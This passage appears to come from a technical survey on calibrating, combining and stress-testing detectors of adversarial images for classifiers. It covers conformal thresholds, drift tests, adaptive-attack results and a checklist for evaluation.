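The next option is to record the scores of past inputs and set the threshold at, say, their 99th percentile. If all those inputs were clean, about 1% of future clean inputs will score above it. If the past inputs include tampered ones, their scores will shift the threshold.

Let α be the share of recorded inputs above the threshold and c the share that the attacker altered. The flagged inputs are a mixture of both kinds, so α = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR, and therefore

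FPR = (α − c × TPR)/(1 − c)

Suppose α is 1% and c is 3%. If the detector scores every tampered input above every clean one, the top 1% consists entirely of tampered inputs, so the threshold raises no false alarms but catches only a third of the attacks. If the detector instead scores all the tampered inputs low, as NSS did with most Square Attack images, the false positive rate rises only to 1.03%. A little contamination can therefore make the detector miss most of the attacks, but it adds few false alarms even in the worst case.

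Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a similar formula for finite samples. They tested it on six image collections with CIFAR10 as the normal data and pictures from other datasets as the outliers. The target false positive rate was 1%:

| Share of outliers in the sample | False positive rate | After removing that share of top scores | Detections with a clean sample, relative to the contaminated one |
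|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.55 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 1.96 times |

The defender shouldn't delete the most suspicious inputs from the sample. Some are clean, and removing them makes the threshold too low, as the third column shows. Recalibrating only on inputs that passed the previous check causes the same problem. Even without tampering, a 1% false positive rate becomes 2% after one such round and 3% after two.

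Bashari and colleagues get better results by having someone label the 50 highest-scoring inputs and removing only the true outliers. With 5% contamination, this gave 1.79 times as many detections as using the contaminated sample unchanged, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. A person can easily spot a house number among photographs of animals but can't see most adversarial changes, so the defender would have to check those 50 images against the originals at the source.

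Their outliers also weren't chosen by an adversary. An attacker who crudely alters slightly more than 1% of inputs while the defender is recording scores can push the 99th percentile above every clean score. Later attacks that look less suspicious than the crude ones will then pass. In Barni and Tondi's games, blinding the defender usually takes a much larger share of fakes. The 99th percentile is more fragile because it depends only on the few highest scores.

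### With a few trusted clean inputs: conformal calibration

A technician could photograph some scenes with the source's camera and bring the files to the defender by hand, or the source could sign a small batch. The defender can then use conformal calibration, which works for any score, whether or not it is a probability. Yun and colleagues use this version:

1. Fix the detectors and the rule for combining them.
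2. Score n clean inputs that had no part in training or choosing the detectors, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the acceptable false positive rate α, and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Flag any future input that scores higher than the k-th score. If k is greater than n, never raise an alarm.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new input that is clean and comes from the same source is equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it lands above position k is therefore at most α, and ties can only lower that chance.

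This also explains why a false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 clean inputs. A new clean input scores higher than all n others with probability 1/(n + 1). With 99 inputs this is exactly 1%, and the threshold is the highest clean score. With 98 it is slightly more than 1%, so no finite threshold meets the target. A 5% rate requires at least 19 inputs and a 0.1% rate at least 999. Bashari and colleagues detected nothing when they calibrated on the clean images among 50 randomly chosen ones with a 1% target.

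The guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the defender might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest score in a single sample of n inputs, the true false positive rate has a (1 − r)^n chance of exceeding r. With 99 inputs, it has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

The defender can use the same formula to test a threshold that a supplier has already chosen. If n clean inputs raise no alarms, the defender can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean inputs without an alarm show only that the rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 inputs without an alarm.

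Yun and colleagues measured this variation with a target of 5%. When they calibrated on 100 clean images, the false positive rate on new images averaged 5.25%, but about one calibration set in twenty gave a rate above 8.3%. With 1,000 images, about one set in twenty gave a rate above 6.2%. Their detector needs clean training images and access to the classifier's layers, so the defender here couldn't run it, but could apply the same thresholding to the minimax score.

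Conformal calibration doesn't improve how a detector ranks inputs, so lowering the false positive rate can mean missing many more attacks. Bista and colleagues scored emails for phishing with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model, and aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. A threshold tuned on ordinary validation data gave a rate of 4.0%. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails lowered it to 0.8%, but also reduced the share of phishing emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, that share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which they consider too low to use.

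Part of the difficulty was that the models gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so the threshold could fall in only a few places. A majority vote among four detectors would be worse, since it has only five possible results. The minimax score can take many more values, which helps when the target is low.

### When clean inputs stop looking like the sample

The conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration inputs and future clean inputs are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A new attack doesn't violate this assumption. It may lower the detection rate, which the guarantee doesn't cover, but it doesn't change how often clean inputs trigger alarms.

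A change in the clean inputs does violate it. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false alarms on ordinary CIFAR10 images and then applied it to harmless variations. The false-alarm rate was 5.2% when brightness changed and 4.7% when contrast changed, but it rose to 35% for noisy images and 79% for pixelated ones. New thresholds based on clean images of each kind brought all the rates to between 4.5% and 5.4%. A server that starts shrinking images could therefore make a well-calibrated detector flag most clean inputs.

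Bista and colleagues show that, in general, the false positive rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new clean inputs, so a small drift can push it only slightly above α.

Recalibration is risky if the defender can't tell drift from an attack. An attacker could add noise to many inputs and wait for the defender to conclude that the camera has changed. If the defender then recalibrates on live inputs, the attacker's noise will no longer set off the alarm. New calibration inputs, like the original ones, have to come by a route the attacker can't access.

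The calibration sample also has to resemble the full variety of clean inputs. If a technician takes all 99 photographs on a sunny afternoon, the threshold is valid only for sunny afternoons. The defender has to recalibrate after adding a detector to the pool or changing its settings. A detector that keeps adapting to live inputs, such as DAD, never satisfies the first step.

### With a stream: test whether the inputs have changed

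A defender who watches a long stream can test for changes without any clean sample. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every input would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Exchangeability martingales avoid this problem. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains them as a gambler betting against the assumption that nothing has changed:

1. For each new input, compute a p-value, which is roughly the share of inputs so far that score at least as high. Break ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
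2. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and places bets that are fair if the p-values really are even. For example, the capital grows by 20% when the p-value is below 0.5 and shrinks by 20% when it is above.
3. Raise an alarm if the capital ever exceeds 1/α, the threshold in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025).

With fair bets, the chance that the capital reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the defender watches. If a change puts 60% of the p-values below 0.5, the capital grows by about 2% per input on average and takes roughly 230 inputs to rise from 1 to 100.

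An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not which ones or why. Nightfall, a new camera or an attacker can trigger it.

The test can also completely miss an attack that began before the defender started watching. If the attacker keeps picking inputs at random at the same rate and choosing methods in the same way, the stream is exchangeable from the first input to the last, so there is no change for the test to detect.

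*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) develops a test that solves this by comparing the stream with a fixed set of trusted clean inputs. The test keeps the false alarm probability below a chosen level at all times, but the size of the clean set limits what it can detect, however long the stream. Unless the defender makes further assumptions, a stricter guarantee that holds for each particular clean set, and not only on average, would leave the test practically unable to detect anything.

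Which shifts the test detects also depends on what it measures. One version detected several kinds of shift early but had almost no power against symmetric shifts, which a version that measures the data's spread did detect. This could matter for a detector like NSS, which gives some attacks very high scores and others very low ones, so the average may barely change. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) discusses changes that these tests miss. An attacker who can alter inputs without changing the distribution of their scores will not set off any test that uses only the scores.

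### What to do after an alarm

The defender can let a flagged input through with a warning, reject it, or ask for a second source, such as another photograph. The right choice depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed attack would do, and on how likely it is that the flagged input was tampered with.

Suppose the loss is 1,000 for acting on a tampered input, 10 for rejecting a clean one, and 1 for taking a second photograph, which shows whether the input was tampered with. When 2.3% of alarms are real, as in the first row of the base-rate table, the expected loss on a flagged input is 23 for accepting it, 9.8 for rejecting it and 1 for asking for another photograph. Even a detector whose alarms are nearly always false can be worth having if the loss from checking is small. If that loss is 20 because the user has to come back the next day, rejecting the input is better.

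Rejecting an input is better than letting it through when the probability of tampering exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm from rejecting a clean input and M is the harm from acting on a tampered one. This threshold is 1% in this example, and would be 50% only if the two errors were equally harmful.

The probability of tampering depends on the attacker, so the defender may prefer a threshold that works tolerably at any level. Yun and colleagues calculate how often the classifier and detector together handle an input correctly, counting a flagged attack as a success and a flagged clean image as a failure. These are their results for FGSM attacks:

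| False positive rate | Clean inputs handled correctly | Tampered inputs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% |

They choose a false positive rate of 10% by multiplying the percentages of clean and tampered inputs handled correctly, which gives a lower limit on overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two percentages, so the smaller one is a tighter lower limit. It favours a 5% false positive rate, with at least 88.5% of inputs handled correctly whatever the attacker does. If at most 1% of inputs are tampered, a 1% false positive rate is best. All this assumes that false alarms and missed tampering are equally bad, and that the defender can consult someone else's labelled results.

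Bista and colleagues use three thresholds, with stronger responses to stronger evidence. An email goes to an analyst if at most 10% of legitimate emails would look as suspicious, and to a specialist if at most 1% would. If at most 0.5% would, it is blocked automatically, but the block can be reversed. The 0.5% threshold requires at least 199 clean samples. At the 10% threshold, up to 990 of the 9,900 clean inputs in the base-rate example could go to an analyst, so the defender may need a stricter limit there.

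A reviewer usually can't see tampering in an image but can see that the label is wrong, as when the classifier labels a panda a gibbon. A wrong label doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the image, since classifiers mislabel some clean images too, but correcting it protects the user in both cases.

Rejecting an image can serve the attacker. Someone who wants a car to ignore a stop sign may get that result if the system discards the picture, so the car needs a safe response to a rejected image, such as slowing down. A second source for the image helps only if the attacker can't alter it too. If the source resends the same file along the same path, a difference between the copies proves that at least one has changed, but matching copies don't prove that the image is clean, because the attacker may have altered both in the same way.

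## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Most results so far assume that the attacker knows the classifier but not the detectors. That assumption is hard to rely on with ready-made detectors, because a supplier who sells or publishes a detector can't easily keep attackers from getting it. Detectors usually do much worse against an adaptive attack, which is designed to fool them as well as the classifier.

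### How ten detectors fared in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered three levels of attacker knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | What happened to the detectors |
|---|---|
| The classifier only (zero knowledge) | Six of the ten were much weaker than their designers believed, which leaves four that held up |
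| The type of detector and how its designers trained it, but not its parameters (limited knowledge) | All five that they tested separately at this level failed |
| The detector's parameters too (perfect knowledge) | All ten failed |

An attacker with limited knowledge trains a copy of the detector on other data and alters images to fool the copy. These images usually fool the original detector too. With one detector that uses the classifier's internal layers, 84% of the images fooled the original, and 98% did when the attacker made the changes 28% larger.

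Attackers with perfect knowledge of the detector nearly always succeeded, so Carlini and Wagner measured how much larger the changes had to be than on an unprotected classifier. Five detectors made no difference, three made a slight difference, and two helped only on simple datasets such as handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, people couldn't tell the altered images from the originals, whichever detector was in use.

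Some of the detectors looked good only because their designers tested them on weak attacks. The detector that reads internal layers caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against CW, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images.

Another detector worked on MNIST but was useless on CIFAR10 because it relied on a quirk of the MNIST digits. Their edge pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the detector had learned to detect the small nonzero values that ordinary attacks leave there.

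The most durable of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked ran the classifier many times, switched off random parts of it each time and flagged inputs on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the altered images in their first adaptive attack. They then found that the attack was poorly suited to this detector, redesigned it and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. However, the changes had to be about five times as large on CIFAR10, though still too small to see, and they considered this the only detector they hadn't completely broken.

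Training a second neural network to recognise adversarial inputs was the least effective approach. The four logit networks in Granese and colleagues' pool are detectors of this kind.

### Adaptive attacks on the minimax pool

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Granese and colleagues attack their own pool of four detectors on CIFAR10. They test attacks that target the classifier and a single detector, then attacks that target the classifier and all four detectors together. A weight sets how strongly the attack is optimized to fool the detectors, and they try weights of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. The strict rule for multi-armed attacks applies again.

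The table gives results for a weight of 0.1, as AUROC / FPR at 95% TPR.

| Attacks on CIFAR10 | Detectors not attacked | One detector at a time | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 limit 5 | 62.1% / 87.1% | 61.3% / 88.6% | 61.2% / 90.4% |
| PGD, L1 limit 40 | 92.1% / 22.7% | 54.4% / 97.0% | 49.1% / 98.0% |
| PGD, L2 limit 2 | 91.9% / 24.1% | 54.6% / 94.6% | 49.0% / 97.0% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD, L∞ limit 0.0625 | 92.0% / 29.6% | 44.3% / 96.2% | 37.9% / 98.0% |
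| The same with Square Attack, L∞ limit 0.125 | 88.9% / 40.8% | 48.6% / 90.7% | 38.5% / 95.9% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD, L∞ limit 0.25 | 95.9% / 8.8% | Not reported | 36.5% / 96.4% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD, L∞ limit 0.5 | 94.6% / 9.7% | 62.1% / 81.3% | 36.7% / 96.2% |

(The 22.7% in the second row is 26.4% in the paper's main results for what should be the same test.)

Nineteen groups of attacks appear in both tests. Across them, the average AUROC is 79.5% when the attacks don't target the detectors, 53.6% when they target one detector at a time and 47.5% when they target all four. To catch 95% of tampered images, the defender would have to flag at least 81% of clean ones in every group. Targeting the detectors made little difference when attacks were limited to very small changes, but the combined detectors were already poor at catching those.

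An AUROC of 36.5% is better than guessing here, since random scores would give roughly 10% under the strict rule, but the combination is still of no practical use against this attacker. At an L∞ limit of 0.25, the threshold that flags 8.8% of clean images catches 95% of tampered images when the attacker ignores the detectors. Against the attacker who knows about them, the threshold still flags 8.8% of clean images, because those images haven't changed. The inequality AUROC ≥ TPR × (1 − FPR) then limits the detection rate to 0.365/0.912, or about 40%.

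The worst-case AUROC may be lower still. In the test on all four detectors, the smallest weight, 0.1, lowered the AUROC most in every group, and at a weight of 10 the AUROC for an L∞ limit of 0.25 rose to 65.4%. Granese and colleagues tried no weights between 0 and 0.1, so they may have missed the one that lowers it most. They also describe attacks on the individual detectors, but an attack aimed directly at the combined score might lower the AUROC further.

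Granese and colleagues then retrained the four networks on adaptive attacks and repeated the test at an L∞ limit of 0.25. The combination now had an AUROC of 54.6%, compared with 36.2% for the best single network. This is good evidence that combining detectors helps under attack. But the combination had to flag 73% of clean images to catch 95% of tampered ones, and they don't say whether the attacker could adapt to the retrained networks.

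### Whether redundancy makes attacks expensive

Granese and colleagues argue that a pool of detectors is better protected when several of them can catch the same attack, because the attacker has to fool them all. They expect this to be difficult, or even prohibitively so. The attacker would also need access to every detector and would have to keep up with additions to the pool. They leave testing this argument to future work.

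The paper's own results give the argument little support. Attacking one detector at a time lowers average AUROC from 79.5% to 53.6%, which is about four fifths of the total fall to 47.5%. The strict rule may exaggerate the effect of these attacks, because they target the four detectors in turn and only one has to succeed. An attacker who knew only one of the detectors might do less damage.

They don't measure how much compute the attacks need, but for this pool it is probably small. A network with three layers of 256 nodes and ten inputs has about 135,000 parameters. The four networks together have about 5% as many parameters as the ResNet-18 classifier, whose gradients the attacker has to compute anyway. The networks also share the same ten inputs, so fooling one probably helps to fool the rest.

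A pool of dissimilar detectors could be hard for this attacker to evade. An attack that makes the logits look normal may need larger pixel changes, which would be easier to detect with a method based on image statistics, such as NSS. Granese and colleagues didn't run adaptive attacks on such a pool, so how much this helps is unknown.

The minimax rule creates a further problem, because the combined score depends only on the lowest and highest scores. Suppose all four detectors give a tampered image 0.95, and the attacker then lowers some of these scores to 0.01:

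| Rule | No detector fooled | One fooled | Three fooled | All four fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Votes to flag | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Fooling one detector halves the minimax score, and fooling two more doesn't lower it further. Whether adding detectors helps therefore depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the attacker needs to fool only whichever detector is easiest to fool, so each added detector makes the attack easier.

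With a low threshold, the attacker has to fool every detector. The combined score is always at least 1/e of the highest score, so to keep it below a threshold of 0.1, the attacker must bring every detector's score below about 0.27. But a clean image will also set off a false alarm if any one detector scores it above about 0.27. The defender therefore has to accept false alarms from the whole pool, and can't find out how many there will be without clean images.

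Like the minimax rule, taking the maximum forces the attacker to fool every detector, whatever the threshold, and it shares that rule's tendency to raise false alarms. A defender mainly worried about adaptive attacks therefore has little reason to prefer the minimax rule.

### Results from 2026

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tests whether detectors that need no training are harder to attack, since they contain no trained detector whose gradients an attacker could follow. It uses a related task, telling AI-generated images from photographs.

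Many image generators contain an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds images from its own generator more accurately than it rebuilds photographs. The detectors measure how much an image differs from its reconstruction, and treat a small difference as a sign that the image is AI-generated. An attacker can alter a generated image so that the autoencoder rebuilds it badly and the detectors classify it as a photograph.

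Demchenko and colleagues tested three detectors this way, using 300 generated images and 100 photographs. The detectors generally fell to an AUROC of 50% or less once the attacker could change each pixel value by 1.2% to 1.6% of the full range. The attacker didn't need to know which detector was in use, because all three measure reconstruction error. Attacks on one autoencoder also worked against others, and against detectors that used three at once.

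These attackers had an easier job than an interceptor, who must also fool a classifier. Still, the experiment shows a risk in pooling detectors that rely on the same evidence. One of the detectors has an optional part that also tests how well the generator can remove noise from the image's code. That part became more reliable as the attack grew stronger, and it partly offset the damage from one of the two attacks. The attacks weren't designed to fool this part, but the result suggests that using different kinds of evidence is worthwhile.

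Some of the best new results don't show how well a detector works against an attacker who knows it. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the activity inside a classifier into a graph, with nodes for its active parts and edges for the connections between them. A second network learns to tell the graphs of clean inputs from those of attacked ones. On CIFAR10, it was 96.8% to 99% accurate on six attacks when trained on each one separately. A version trained only on attacks that use the classifier's parameters was also about 98% accurate on attacks that only query it.

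Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed to evade the detector, so its very high scores don't show that it would still detect attacks in a retest like Carlini and Wagner's. The detector also has to read the classifier's internal values and parameters. For each attack on CIFAR10, its training set had 800 clean images and 800 attacked ones, so a defender without data couldn't train it.

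Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested their detector against an attacker who knows it. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to label attacked images correctly. The training attacks are designed to fool both networks and to imitate the internal activity typical of the attacker's target class, which the paper calls an activation signature. The detector flags an image as suspicious if the verifier gives a low probability to the label the classifier chose.

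The verifier and four older kinds of detector each faced attacks designed for that detector. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 3.1% of its range. The detectors flagged about 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Attacks that got past it, CIFAR10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Classifier's highest probability | 99% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Energy, a score computed from all the logits | 99% | 97% | 99.9% |
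| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Simple classifier on internal values | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The verifier is clearly the best of these, but more than half of the attacks still got past it. It had trained only on L∞ attacks, and CW attacks with an L2 limit of 3 got past it 96% of the time on CIFAR10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left adaptive attacks out of training, the AUROC on CIFAR10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%. Removing the activation signatures instead raised it, from 79.1% to 83.2% on average over three runs. The signatures mainly help the verifier label clean images correctly, so most of the protection comes from training on attacks that target the verifier itself. That training requires the classifier's parameters and a full labelled training set, 15% of which they set aside to choose thresholds. A defender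 without data would have to get the finished verifier from whoever trained the classifier.

Such a detector may stop working when the owner replaces the classifier, because the new network internally represents the same image differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector from one network to another and tests it with four attacks that target both the classifier and the detector. Overall, the adapted detector beat one trained from scratch on the new network. But adapting it required labelled images, and when these were very scarce, training from scratch did about as well.

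### What a robust detector would imply

An adaptive test can fail only because the attack was weak, as the first attempt on the randomised detector did. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a way to check, without running any attack, whether a claimed detection rate is plausible. It proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

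Treat the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within ε, gives the right label or rejects it. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
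3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust to changes of up to ε on some image, and an attacker changes that image by at most ε/2. If the system accepts the altered image, it labels it correctly because the change is smaller than ε. If the system rejects it, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2, since the original is one. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and so at most ε from the original. The system therefore labels that image correctly too.

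Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The new classifier is far too slow to use, because nobody knows how to search all the images within ε/2 in a reasonable time, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If so, a claim to have built a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built the classifier itself.

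To apply the check, add up the ways in which the system can fail:

robust error ≤ false positive rate + miss rate + classifier's ordinary error rate

At an L∞ limit of 0.25, the minimax combination flags 8.8% of clean images and misses 5% of tampered ones, and its classifier mislabels 6.7% of clean test images, for a total of 20.5%. If the detector caught every kind of attack as well as it caught the ones tested, there would be a classifier that gets at least 79.5% of images right when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 0.125. That classifier would do far better than the best CIFAR10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison, which got 44% right at a limit of 0.051, about two-fifths as large.

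Granese and colleagues make no such claim, since their figures are for attackers who ignore the detectors. But someone who read the figures as a measure of robustness could have seen from this calculation that they were implausibly high. In the adaptive test on the same group of attacks, the detection rate at that threshold was at most 40%.

The same calculation for two of the 2026 detectors gives:

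| Detector and test on CIFAR10 | False positives + misses + classifier errors | Implied classifier | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTrace, PGD, limit up to 0.3 | 1% + 9.5% + 5% | 84.5% right at 0.15 | 44% at 0.051 |
| Verifier, adaptive PGD, limit 0.031 | 5.6% + 57.2% + 7.0% | 30.2% right at 0.016 | 79% at 0.016 |

The NeuroTrace figures can't plausibly hold against an attacker who knows the detector. The verifier's figures are much easier to believe because they are well within what classifiers could already do by 2022. Anyone using this check today should compare a detector's figures with those of the best current classifier, which may be better than the classifiers in the table.

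Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art at the time. For example, a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR10, when the best one had 30%. Feature squeezing on ImageNet implied 67%, compared with 54%. Tramèr attributes this mainly to a lack of adaptive tests, and notes that other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

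Even the detectors with adaptive tests weren't all convincing. One reportedly did well on MNIST against changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that much freedom could turn one digit into another, which no detector could identify as tampered, so the attack used in the test must have been weak.

The factor of two also seems about right in practice. Among classifiers and detectors with mathematically guaranteed performance, Tramèr found a classifier with 39% accuracy at a limit of 0.016 and a detector with 37% at twice that limit.

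A suspicious result from this check doesn't prove that the detector fails, since a slow classifier might really be able to beat the fast ones. The check applies only to detectors meant to withstand every attack within ε, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches 95% of attackers who are unaware of it. It also needs a false positive rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, and many papers report only an AUROC. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of their size doesn't give distances that add up as the proof requires.

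### A test with borrowed data

A defender without data can run such a test on a public dataset. Bad results are more informative than good ones, because an attack that gets past the detectors on public photographs will probably also work on the real inputs, while a low false positive rate may not carry over to a different camera.

The defender in this setting also lacks the classifier's parameters, so the strongest attacks have to be run by someone else, such as the company that hosts the classifier or the supplier of the detectors. The following list covers what to ask for or do:

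1. **Decide what the attacker knows.** Assume perfect knowledge of any detector that others can buy or download. If the defender keeps something secret, such as a key or a set of reference images, withhold only that from the test attacker. *GeoDetect* (2026) tests a detector for models like CLIP this way: the attacker knows the model, the type of detector, the score and the rule for setting the threshold, but the final test uses a different batch of clean images.
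2. **Choose the images.** They should have the same classes, size and compression as the real inputs, and nobody should have used them to train the classifier or the detectors. Use at least two datasets, and don't rely on MNIST.
3. **Fix the pool, the combining rule and the threshold before any attack.** Set the threshold on one part of the clean images and measure false alarms on another.
4. **Start with attacks that ignore the detectors.** Include small and large changes, several norms, CW and a query-only method. Report each attack separately as well as under the strict rule. A detector that fails here needs no further testing.
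5. **Attack each detector, then all of them, then the combined score.** Try a wide range of weights between fooling the classifier and fooling the detectors, and extend the range if the worst result is at one end of it.
6. **Check that the attacks are strong enough.** A larger limit should make the attacker more successful, and with a very large one the attacker should nearly always win. If that doesn't happen, the attack is probably at fault. If nobody will share the parameters, use query-only attacks on the whole system, or attack a substitute classifier and detector, and treat the results as optimistic.
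7. **Report both error rates.** Carlini and Wagner recommend giving at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. With 1,000 clean images, a true rate of 1% means about ten false alarms, give or take three. With 1,000 attacked images, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three points.
8. **Compare the minimax score with simpler rules.** Run the mean, the maximum, a majority vote and each detector alone on the same images. Repeat the adaptive attack for each rule, since an attack designed for one may be weak against another.
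9. **Apply Tramèr's check.** If the figures imply a classifier much better than any that exists, look for a stronger attack before trusting them.
10. **Repeat the test after every change.** A new classifier, a new detector or a new threshold can all change the result, and so can the publication of a better attack.
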